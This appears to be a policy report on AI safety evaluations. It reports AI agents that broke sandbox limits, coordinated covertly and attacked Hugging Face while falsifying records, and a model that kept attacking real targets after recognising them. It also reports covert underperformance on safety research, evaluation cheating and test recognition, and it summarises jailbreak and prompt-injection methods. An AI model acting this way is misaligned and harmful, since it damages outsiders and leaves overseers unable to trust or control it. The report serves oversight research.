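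An uplift study, which measures how much a model improves a person's performance, is a less complete measure for cyberattacks than for biology because a model can carry out a cyberattack with hardly any human involvement. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through UK AISI's Zero Energy network without human direction. For an attacker who only has to choose a target and start the program, the model's own success rate may be a better measure than uplift. Trials with people are still useful for studying the steps that models do badly and for finding out whether beginners can get the model running.

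### Why scores can be too low

A test score is a minimum measure of a model's ability, since it shows what the model did with the instructions, tools and time it received. Testers call the work of getting a model's best performance "elicitation", and poor elicitation can hide an ability completely. This may have happened in the 2024 government tests, where an early version of o1 struggled to call tools.

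A small token budget also lowers scores. UK AISI allows models 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges and expects that they would get further with more, which a state or a criminal gang could afford. Testers can raise the limit and report the score at several levels of spending. If the score is still rising at the highest level, readers will know that the model has not reached its maximum. This costs more, and it doesn't help if somebody discovers a method after release that the testers didn't think of.

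Human trials can underestimate a model for the same reasons. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in using AI, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. The researchers accept that more proficient beginners might have done better, and they advise against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Adding a third group with thorough training in AI or help from an expert user might address this, but it would require more participants, and these trials are already too small.

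### Why scores can be too high

A model's training text may already include a test's questions and answers, and people can come across them too. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a few participants found questions from two of the public tests online. The researchers stopped collecting data early for one test. Participants could find very few questions from the other, and the researchers asked them not to look at the answers.

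The usual way to stop models from training on test questions is to keep the questions private. When CAISI assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on a public and a private software test, the model trailed much further behind on the private one. But a private test is harder for outsiders to check, and it becomes less private each time a developer runs it. NIST still considers measuring the overlap between training data and test questions an unsolved problem.

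Several of the biology and cyber tests already have a different problem, saturation, which means that the best models score close to the maximum. *ABC-Bench* (2026) describes a set of biology tasks that major developers use to test AI agents, and reports that leading models already match or exceed human experts on it. If a developer's safety threshold is "as good as an expert", almost every new model will now reach it on this test.

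Testers usually respond by writing harder questions, though models can catch up quickly, as they did on the virology tests. Laboratory trials leave much more room for results to improve. When about 95% of participants fail, even a very large improvement would leave the success rate far below 100%.

AI agents can also cheat. The testing software usually checks only the final answer, so an agent can sometimes pass without solving the problem, for instance by finding the solution in a file that the testers forgot to remove or by looking it up online. In December 2025, CAISI published a write-up on how models cheat in agent evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Research Blog*. The write-up included lessons from CAISI's own use of AI tools to review transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent did.

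Transcripts are the obvious place to look for cheating, because an agent that cheats can give the same final answer as one that doesn't. But a single cyber test may produce millions of words, far more than a small staff can read. An AI model can search them all and pass suspicious cases to a person, although it will make mistakes. The testers can then close the loophole and run the task again. In cyber tests, they also have to decide what counts as cheating. If a model gets the flag by breaking into the testing software, its score on that puzzle is meaningless, but it has still shown a skill that the testers would want to know about.

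### Models that recognise a test or hold back

Test scores can also mislead if a model recognises that it is being tested and acts differently. Apollo Research thought this was possible with GPT-6 Astra, which often recognised when it was being tested. The effect is most serious for tests of behaviour, since a model that avoids misconduct only when it suspects it is being watched will look safer than it is. Recognition alone doesn't prove that a score is wrong, because a model can know it is being tested and still perform as it otherwise would.

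More realistic tests reduce the problem, but testers have to keep improving them as models get better at spotting small signs of artificiality. Testers can also compare runs in which a model mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't. This works only if the model's written reasoning reflects what influences its behaviour.

A model could also underperform on purpose, making a dangerous ability look weak. This would undermine capability tests in particular, because they depend on the model performing as well as it can. Uplift studies could have the same problem, because a model that held back with testers might also hold back with trial participants and then help a real user fully.

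Testers can look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming. One sign is that it solves hard problems but fails much easier ones of the same kind. Another is that its score drops when testers tell it that a high result will lead to restrictions. Neither sign is conclusive, because models also have uneven abilities for ordinary reasons. A model that underperformed consistently, at every level of difficulty and under every description of the task, would be much harder to distinguish from one that lacked the ability.

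## What is tested about a model's own security?

An AI model can also be the target of an attack. Someone might persuade it to answer requests it would normally refuse, hide instructions in an email it reads for its user, tamper with its training, or steal the file that contains it. Capability tests provide little information about these attacks. Government testers have published detailed results on refusals and hidden instructions, but much less is public about tampering and theft.

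### Refusing harmful requests

In July 2026, CAISI assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and placed it well behind the best American models at hacking. CAISI also tested which requests the model would refuse. It wrote 30 cyber requests that covered planning attacks, writing exploits, sabotage and getting past defences. Each had an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, because defenders do much of the same work as attackers and a model can't tell from the task alone which of them is asking.

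GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and kept the one that worked best. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the time, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. CAISI scores detail as well as compliance because a jailbroken model may comply without giving useful information.

By contrast, GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks CAISI gave it from ExploitBench, where the model works as an agent and no one states a criminal purpose. CAISI counted how many messages each model completed, up to 300, before it refused or a filter blocked it. Ten tasks is a small sample, and a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still have about a one in 18 chance of refusing none of the ten. But the difference suggests that GLM-5.2 reacts mainly to stated bad intent, which a sensible attacker would hide.

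GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions much more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a model that gave wrong answers would look as badly protected as one that gave correct ones.

The American models had their filters switched on for these tests, unlike in the capability tests, while GLM-5.2 again had none. The comparison therefore reflects what a user would encounter with each model, but it doesn't show which company trained its model to refuse more reliably.

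### How long does a jailbreak take?

UK AISI concentrates on universal jailbreaks, single methods that each work on a wide range of harmful requests. By December 2025 it had found one in every system it had tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. How long the testers took is therefore more informative than whether they succeeded.

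The time needed to break a system's safeguards has risen sharply for some systems. UK AISI used requests about biological misuse to compare two systems released six months apart. An expert broke the older one's safeguards in ten minutes with an attack that was already public. Breaking the newer one's took more than seven hours and required a new attack, and UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

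Hours of expert work are a rough measure, as Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a UK AISI researcher, acknowledges. The talk and the institute's report together give three comparisons:

| What differed | Quicker to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, two systems six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Developer, both models recent | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
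| Type of request, same model | About 10 minutes, for other harmful requests | About 5 hours, for biological misuse |

A company can truthfully report strong protection against biological misuse while users post harmful answers from its model on other subjects. UK AISI suggests that subjects with few innocent uses are easier to defend, because a filter can block more without annoying ordinary customers. Figures in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) fit this explanation. On deliberately difficult examples, the company's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biological cases but only 80.6% of the cyber ones.

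UK AISI found little sign that smarter models are better at recognising attempts to trick them, as some researchers had hoped. In a public competition it ran with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, a model's score on a difficult science exam explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted attack (R² = 0.097). A model can even become easier to break if it grows too capable for the weaker model that monitors it. UK AISI attributes most of the improvement in security to the money and effort that companies put into defences.

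UK AISI does not name the systems in these comparisons. That may help it keep the companies' cooperation, but a customer can't find out which product broke in half an hour.

### Results for named models

According to The Decoder, UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. For GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, UK AISI reported jailbreaks over several rounds and OpenAI tried to fix them. UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding flaws and writing exploits, and the jailbroken model seemed to lose none of its skill on public cyber benchmarks.

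By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks UK AISI reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks, close to its normal score of 83.6%. With blocking on, it completed 10.0% at first and 0% after OpenAI strengthened its defences. That improvement was measured against only one attack, and UK AISI kept finding others.

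UK AISI had access that a criminal wouldn't have. It could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and it could see immediately how the filters had classified each message. This access helps testers find weaknesses quickly, so an outsider would probably need more hours than UK AISI did, particularly as OpenAI may suspend an account after repeated attempts.

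Hours of human work may be becoming an outdated measure, because in February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, instead estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking a model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold across the four leading models tested. FAR.AI jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000.

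FAR.AI's and UK AISI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol can both be right, although they seem inconsistent. UK AISI had inside information and was attacking versions that OpenAI was still repairing, while FAR.AI's figure shows only that its own attacks failed up to a certain cost. A price above $14,000 would discourage a casual attacker but would do little to deter a state.

Protection does not improve with every release. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra resisted jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI found in November that resistance had declined in the GPT-6.2 models and adjusted which high-risk requests they would refuse. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cannot show whether the adjustment worked, because the testers had switched off the cyber safeguards.

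### Safeguards on open-weight models

A company that runs its own model controls everything between the user and the model. It can screen requests, watch for suspicious accounts and fix a weakness within a day. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the refusals trained into it and perhaps a separate filter. They can run the model without the filter, and UK AISI reports that basic techniques can remove the trained refusals with few resources. The developer can't fix weaknesses in the downloaded copy because it no longer controls it.

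CAISI therefore treats its refusal results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. The results measure only what an attacker can get by prompting, which still matters for people who have little technical skill or who use the model through a hosting company. But CAISI tested its own copy and warns that Z.ai's online service might give different results, especially on safeguards.

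According to the published summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The difference may be even larger for a determined attacker, because once one person has removed an open-weight model's refusals, everyone else can download the altered version.

Developers have few ways to limit the dangerous information a model can provide once its refusals are gone. One is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. UK AISI has seen early evidence that this can remove harmful abilities and keep useful ones, though it is unclear how precisely it does so in practice. The method also seems better suited to biology than to hacking, since a model that is good at writing and repairing software will probably contain much of the knowledge an attacker needs.

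A developer can also delay releasing a model's weights, which gives defenders time to repair their software before attackers have the model. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the model's launch page and warned that open-weight models with leading cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but the concern is reasonable.

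Safeguards on closed models similarly give defenders time to prepare. UK AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between defenders learning of an ability and attackers getting cheap access to it. It estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones at hacking. If that gap holds, even a perfect safeguard on a closed model would keep a new hacking ability from becoming widely available for only about four to seven months.

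### Agent hijacking

An AI assistant that manages someone's email might open a message containing the sentence "forward the last ten invoices to this address". It should treat the sentence as text written by a stranger, but it may follow it as an instruction. This is agent hijacking, which security researchers also call indirect prompt injection. It can happen without any mistake by the user, who may never notice.

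CAISI uses HijackEval, a private benchmark, to test whether a model will follow malicious instructions planted in the material it works with. The model works in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. Testers hide instructions in this material and record whether the model carries them out, fully or partly. For GLM-5.2, they used four malicious tasks and three hiding places. They chose the most effective of 31 publicly available attacks for each model and situation by using a separate set of practice cases, much as a real attacker would rehearse.

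None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, but developers can train their models to ignore attacks that are public. CAISI therefore also used an automated system that writes an attack, sees how the model responds, and tries again with an improved attack. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this than the other open-weight models and fewer than the American ones. This test was much narrower than the one with public attacks, with only one malicious task, one place to hide the attack, and five runs per model. The American models also had their system-level safeguards on, which may account for part of their lead.

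Being able to alter an open-weight model matters less for hijacking than for misuse, because the person who controls the model is the victim, who wants to keep its protections, rather than an attacker who wants to remove them. A business choosing an open-weight model for its own email assistant can therefore take some reassurance from GLM-5.2's hijacking results, even though the model's refusals would not stop a criminal from misusing it.

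For the newest American models, most published figures come from developers and the firms they work with. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks on the company's own test, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. The success rate of attacks fell from about one in 27 to about one in 480. This is a large improvement, but sending an email costs almost nothing, and someone who sent 10,000 comparable attacks could still expect around 20 to succeed.

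Gray Swan's outside test was harder. It used 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions and counted a scenario as a failure if any of 15 attempts succeeded. The estimated failure rate was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference between Astra's 0.21% and 8.5% comes partly from the attacks and partly from the number of attempts, so a hijacking score is hard to interpret without knowing both.

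A benchmark of hidden instructions may also miss the worst cases. CAISI's 2025 attack on ChatGPT Agent exploited new security vulnerabilities in the product. OpenAI says this kind of work involves both AI agent security and traditional cybersecurity, and will need new best practices. An agent that usually ignores a malicious email could still be unsafe if the browser or computer it uses has a flaw. HijackEval's simulated office can't reveal a flaw in a real company's product, so testers need to attack the product as well.

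### Backdoors and hidden loyalties

A hidden loyalty is a model's secret tendency to favour somebody, such as a government or one of the developer's executives. Unlike a backdoor, it may not need a particular trigger. The model might, for example, give slightly worse legal advice to one company's rivals, and each answer on its own would look like an ordinary mistake.

Neither is easy to find by prompting the model. If a backdoor's trigger were five words chosen at random from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be 10²⁰ possible triggers, and testing them all at a billion a second would take more than 3,000 years. Prompting is practical only if the tester can roughly guess the trigger.

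The alternative is to examine the model's internal activity. UK AISI has tried this on a related problem, using probes to detect when a model deliberately underperforms. The probes worked well on small models, but their accuracy fell on a larger one doing a more complicated task. A backdoor may be even harder to detect, since the model's internal activity may show nothing unusual until the trigger appears.

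CAISI's mandate mentions backdoors only in adversaries' systems, and its published work does not test for them even there. The GLM-5.2 assessment covers abilities, hijacking and safeguards, but not backdoors. The closest published test is a score for Chinese models that NIST calls "CCP alignment", the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points a model agrees with when asked. This detects open bias, but a model with a secret loyalty could easily pass by answering political questions neutrally and behaving differently in other situations.

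The 2024 joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 covered no backdoor tests either. It is unclear from the public record whether CAISI has since tested an American model for backdoors, perhaps in a classified setting. Such a test would need deeper access than the institutes had in 2024. Testers need the developer's help to inspect the internals of a closed American model, which they can do on their own with an open-weight Chinese model.

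The duty is confined to adversaries, but hostile developers are probably not the only people who can plant a backdoor. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, so an outsider can try to plant a trigger by publishing doctored pages and hoping a developer collects them. In October 2025 UK AISI concluded from work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, that such attacks may be easier than researchers had believed. An American company could therefore release a model with a backdoor it neither intended nor noticed.

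### Protecting the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which a developer stores as very large files. A thief who copied them and had enough computers to run them would have the whole model and could remove its safeguards, as with any open-weight release. The jailbreak results for GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 would not apply to a copy without those safeguards. Much of the case for safeguards depends on the difference between closed and open models, which weight security preserves.

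Most public information about a model's own security comes from the companies. OpenAI lists restrictions on who can reach the weights, hardened computer systems, limits on what data can leave its network, monitoring, and staff who look for intruders and for employees who might steal. For GPT-6 Astra, it added encryption and tighter access controls for checkpoints. These measures are sensible, but the cards that describe them give no test results for them, so an outsider can't tell, for example, whether a skilled intruder could get around the limits on outgoing data.

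At least one voluntary arrangement covered weight security. In their July 2023 commitments to the Biden White House, the companies promised to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat protections for unreleased weights, but each company could decide how much was enough. CAISI's agreements are unpublished, so it is unknown whether they cover weight security. NIST's page on the centre lists developing guidelines for the security of AI systems among its duties, which could include securing weights, but the page doesn't mention them. The framework under the June 2026 executive order may set rules for protecting a model while officials have access to it, but the government has withheld the framework.

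A real test of weight security would have little in common with the other tests in this field, because questioning a model can't show how secure the developer's building is or whether its staff are loyal. Testers would have to attack the developer's network, with permission, and try to reach the weights or persuade an employee to hand them over. Governments and private security firms both have people who can do this. A developer might reasonably hesitate to give a government team a detailed account of its weaknesses, and would certainly not want the results in a public report. It could still publish who carried out the test and when, and whether it had fixed the serious problems.

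If classified testing requires a copy of the model on government machines, the government's security would matter as much as the company's.

Protecting a model's files also doesn't stop a rival from acquiring some of its abilities through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation for the GPT-6.2 models.

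## Do the tests cover what models do on their own, and models not yet released?

Tests of CBRN and cyber abilities usually assume that a person wants to cause harm and uses the model as a tool. They measure how much the model would help and how easily such a person could get that help. But a model can also do harm that nobody asked for, and filters that look for malicious users do little to prevent it. In the worst case, which researchers call loss of control, the developer can no longer direct or stop the model.

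Testing timed to a model's release can also miss dangers that arise while only the developer is using it. Developers first use new models internally to write code, run experiments and take practice hacking tests, and some of these models are never released. In July 2026, agents in an internal test at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. OpenAI had no plans to release the main model behind the attack.

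### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to May, when the company was training several research models for its own use. In many of the training exercises, the agents had no permission to contact each other or use the internet, but some found ways to do both. They used an internal system as an improvised message board. One team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, but the leaders who dealt with it did not know about the board. Their staff rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the messages, and the company restarted its hacking tests.

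Within days the agents had a new board. They were working on ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 software flaws. It includes 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among those 198.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board. They sent over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents could already produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they believed the scoring software would check how they had got those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that software worked. OpenAI's version made no such check, so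 the attack could not have raised their scores. Some agents wrote that the attack was unethical and stayed out of it.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords for other systems, inside OpenAI. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reported at the end of July that other outside services were also affected.

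Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. A security alert on 19 July prompted OpenAI to investigate its own systems. It found the connection the next day and made it public on 21 July.

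### Anthropic, and the testers themselves

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, with the first break-in in April. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

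Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. Claude therefore mistook real systems for part of the exercise, at least at first. In one case it reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another it published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real computers.

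The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 suspected it, then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure to make a model pursue the goals its developer intends. That is fair for the open connection, which was a human mistake, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking after recognising that its targets were real. Anthropic is right, though, that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

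UK AISI had its own incident that month, in which Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions during a cyber test. According to OpenAI (2026), UK AISI had told the agents which networks they could attack but not how they could use the open internet. UK AISI noticed unusual data transfers three days after the test began and contained the activity within about an hour. It then paused its most dangerous cyber tests. By 1 October it was resuming most of the work, having restricted internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

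| Tester | When the activity began | When the tester found it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May; Hugging Face attack from 10 July | 19–20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Anthropic, with Irregular | April | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| UK AISI | On or after 25 July | 28 July | Early August |

Meta has also said that one of its models hacked a real system during testing, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major companies, according to The Decoder.

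### Could a test before release have caught it?

A test that starts when a developer plans a launch would not have covered the main model in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes that model as an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release. The early-access window in Executive Order 14409 has the same gap, because it is counted back from a planned release to trusted partners. CAISI's agreements might cover such models, but their terms are unpublished, and none of CAISI's public reports covers a model that its developer meant to keep for itself.

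The answer is less clear for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month. Sol agents played a smaller part, copying some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. UK AISI had tested the model's safeguards before launch, but it was checking whether a person could trick the model into helping with an attack. When UK AISI later built a test for unauthorised attacks, Sol made the most serious kind of attempt in 6% of runs. At that rate, 50 runs would have had about a 95% chance of producing at least one such attempt. But UK AISI wrote the test after the incidents, when it knew what to look for, and the test follows one agent at a time, while the July attack depended on hundreds of agents sharing what they found.

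A test of the finished product might also have been falsely reassuring. OpenAI found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. A test under those conditions would be accurate for customers' use but would greatly underestimate the risk from the same model inside the company.

In Anthropic's case, a test before release might have shown that Opus 4.7 would continue an attack on a real target, but not that somebody had left a practice network connected to the internet. Evidence of the first incident went unnoticed in Anthropic's records for about three months because nobody looked for it.

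Monitoring would probably have helped more than any test. OpenAI uses AI systems to read its agents' written reasoning and flag suspicious activity, but it was not running them on these evaluations. The company says the system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI had by then used what it knew about the incident to improve its monitors. The agents had also been working on ways to falsify their own records, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it checked.

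### Tests of how models behave

UK AISI has published much more than CAISI on what models do on their own. UK AISI has tested whether models can copy themselves or break out of sealed-off environments, and whether they would sabotage AI safety research. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In October it published an inquiry into why Mythos 5 had attacked outsiders during a UK AISI test.

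Its most detailed public result comes from *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), which uses 100 scenarios based on the summer's incidents. In each, the model is given a hard hacking exercise after earlier attempts have failed, and it seems to have internet access by accident. Other AI models simulate everything it encounters, so no real system is at risk. The researchers test whether it will try to slip malicious code into a stranger's open-source project to win.

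Astra made that attempt in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which was tested on fewer scenarios. In the ten scenarios that most often led Astra to take unauthorised actions, UK AISI added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Unauthorised actions fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. That is a large drop from adding one sentence, but 8% is still high for a model that had just been given an explicit limit.

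In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs. It always got an automated reply telling it to continue and use its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this reply as approval, sometimes after noting that the message was automated. UK AISI's testing software sends this reply by default, so an evaluator could easily give such "approval" without meaning to.

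Astra often discussed whether its surroundings were real, and Souly and colleagues accept that suspecting it was in a simulation may have made it more willing to attack. They had also switched off the filters that would probably have blocked much of this behaviour in the public version. The 29% figure is therefore weak evidence of what customers would see. It is more relevant to laboratories, which often run models without those filters.

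OpenAI's results point the other way. Gooding quotes an OpenAI test in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive actions in realistic office and browsing tasks. Both sets of results could be correct if Astra learned to respect limits in the situations OpenAI had thought of, but not in the ones UK AISI invented. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". UK AISI finished its test before the public release, according to its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), but the full results came out only on 28 September.

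Private testers compare models from more companies. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) reports cheating in 0.8% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model. A model that rarely cheats may still ignore limits on hacking, which UK AISI measured separately.

Some misconduct is much harder to detect than an attack. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks with different stated purposes. It completed about 16% of the graded items when the stated purpose was to make AI more capable, and about 10% when it was safety research. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference.

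The drop was associated with Astra's ethical doubts about the work, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thinks it would arguably have been right for Astra to refuse many of these tasks openly. But Astra underperformed without saying so, and the company's monitors mostly missed it, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*. Such hidden underperformance could also make capability tests understate what a model can do.

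UK AISI had reported in September that it found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research unprompted. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding, since a model can do a job badly without sabotaging it. But it suggests that a short outside test can miss problems that people who work with the model every day notice. OpenAI also found that the gap had grown during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, so an early checkpoint might have looked better than the finished model.

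### Looking inside the company

On 12 October 2026, UK AISI warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that progress had outpaced several of the practices people use to oversee advanced models, especially with risks "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". It set out the controls it considers most urgent and offered to develop them with companies. The guidance is explicitly not a set of requirements, though it could later inform formal standards.

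In 2024, UK AISI was already suggesting tests at intervals throughout a model's life, for example when a model in training beats the previous best scores on general benchmarks. Under such a rule, OpenAI's research model might have qualified for testing whether or not anybody planned to sell it. OpenAI has since moved in the same direction. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It doesn't settle who outside the company would check them.

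GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes giving independent evaluators much the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee has. It recommends that they first assess how the company monitors its AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and how well aligned its models are. The evaluators would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The heads of several leading developers have committed to hosting such assessments.

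METR's investigation at OpenAI was an early, small version of this. Three researchers spent six days on the premises and read transcripts outsiders would not normally see. But OpenAI chose which dates they could study, and its choice excluded the warning signs in May and the company's response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the report notes any important removal. METR took no payment, but admits it knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. A government team that relied on invitations would face similar pressure. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. It would need more goodwill to see an internal prototype than a product about to go on sale.

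### Is a model's conduct the government's business?

Some people would limit government testing to misuse, because officials have secret knowledge about it that companies lack. Officials have no such advantage in explaining why a language model cheats, while developers have the training records and the staff. CAISI also has little money for the risks it already covers. Tests of conduct are less settled than tests of hacking skill, as the opposite results for Astra show. The tests themselves can also harm outsiders, as UK AISI's incident showed.

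But when a model is very good at hacking, it matters little to the victim whether a person misused the model or the model acted on its own. Hugging Face would have faced much the same damage if a criminal gang had been directing the agents. If a foreign intelligence service had broken into 41 of its servers, the break-in would have been treated as a security matter, not a product quality problem. A government also can't count on the developer to raise the alarm, since OpenAI took about a week to discover what its agents had done and Anthropic took about three months.

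This second view is more persuasive, at least for models with strong cyber abilities. It doesn't justify government tests of every kind of misbehaviour. A model that cheats on a programming exercise is mainly a problem for the customer who paid for the program. Officials also don't need to become experts in why models behave as they do, because the July incidents were also failures of containment and detection, which security agencies understand well. These agencies could test whether an agent could leave a developer's test environment, and whether anyone would notice within an hour. UK AISI has begun to do part of this by attacking the monitors that AI companies use internally. A human tester can play the part of the misbehaving model in such tests, which avoids the problem of a model recognising that it is being tested.

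## Do voluntary tests change what companies do?

Companies sometimes fix a model after an outside test, but they have publicly documented a specific fix for only about one in seven of the most serious findings. This estimate comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study by Harvard's Belfer Center. The study covers tests by universities and private evaluators as well as government institutes, so it describes how companies respond to outside testers in general.

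### The Belfer Center's count

The researchers gathered 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 and drew 1,120 distinct findings from them. They classified 211 as adverse, meaning that testers had observed a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer. They used the developers' own safety frameworks to decide what counts as a hazard, so companies can't easily dismiss the findings as irrelevant. Of the adverse findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

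The researchers found no specific and proportionate company response to 154 of those 179 findings (86%). They counted a response only if the company had publicly described a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and had explicitly linked it to the finding. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%) in some documented way, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

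The 86% figure is the share of findings without a public response, and companies may have ignored far fewer. A company may fix a weakness quietly to avoid helping the next attacker or crediting an outsider. If companies silently fixed half of the 154 findings without a public response, they dealt with 57% of the significant findings, not 14%. People outside the companies can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

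The study probably also understates the effect of government tests. CAISI and UK AISI usually give developers their findings privately before a launch, and problems that developers fix then may never appear in a published report. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, and it may still be small.

### Fixes after government tests

The clearest documented case of a voluntary test changing what a company did is still from 2025, when CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. OpenAI also worked to fix the jailbreaks that UK AISI reported in GPT-5.6 before its launch, although UK AISI kept finding new ones. In both cases, OpenAI patched weaknesses in its safeguards but did not abandon the product.

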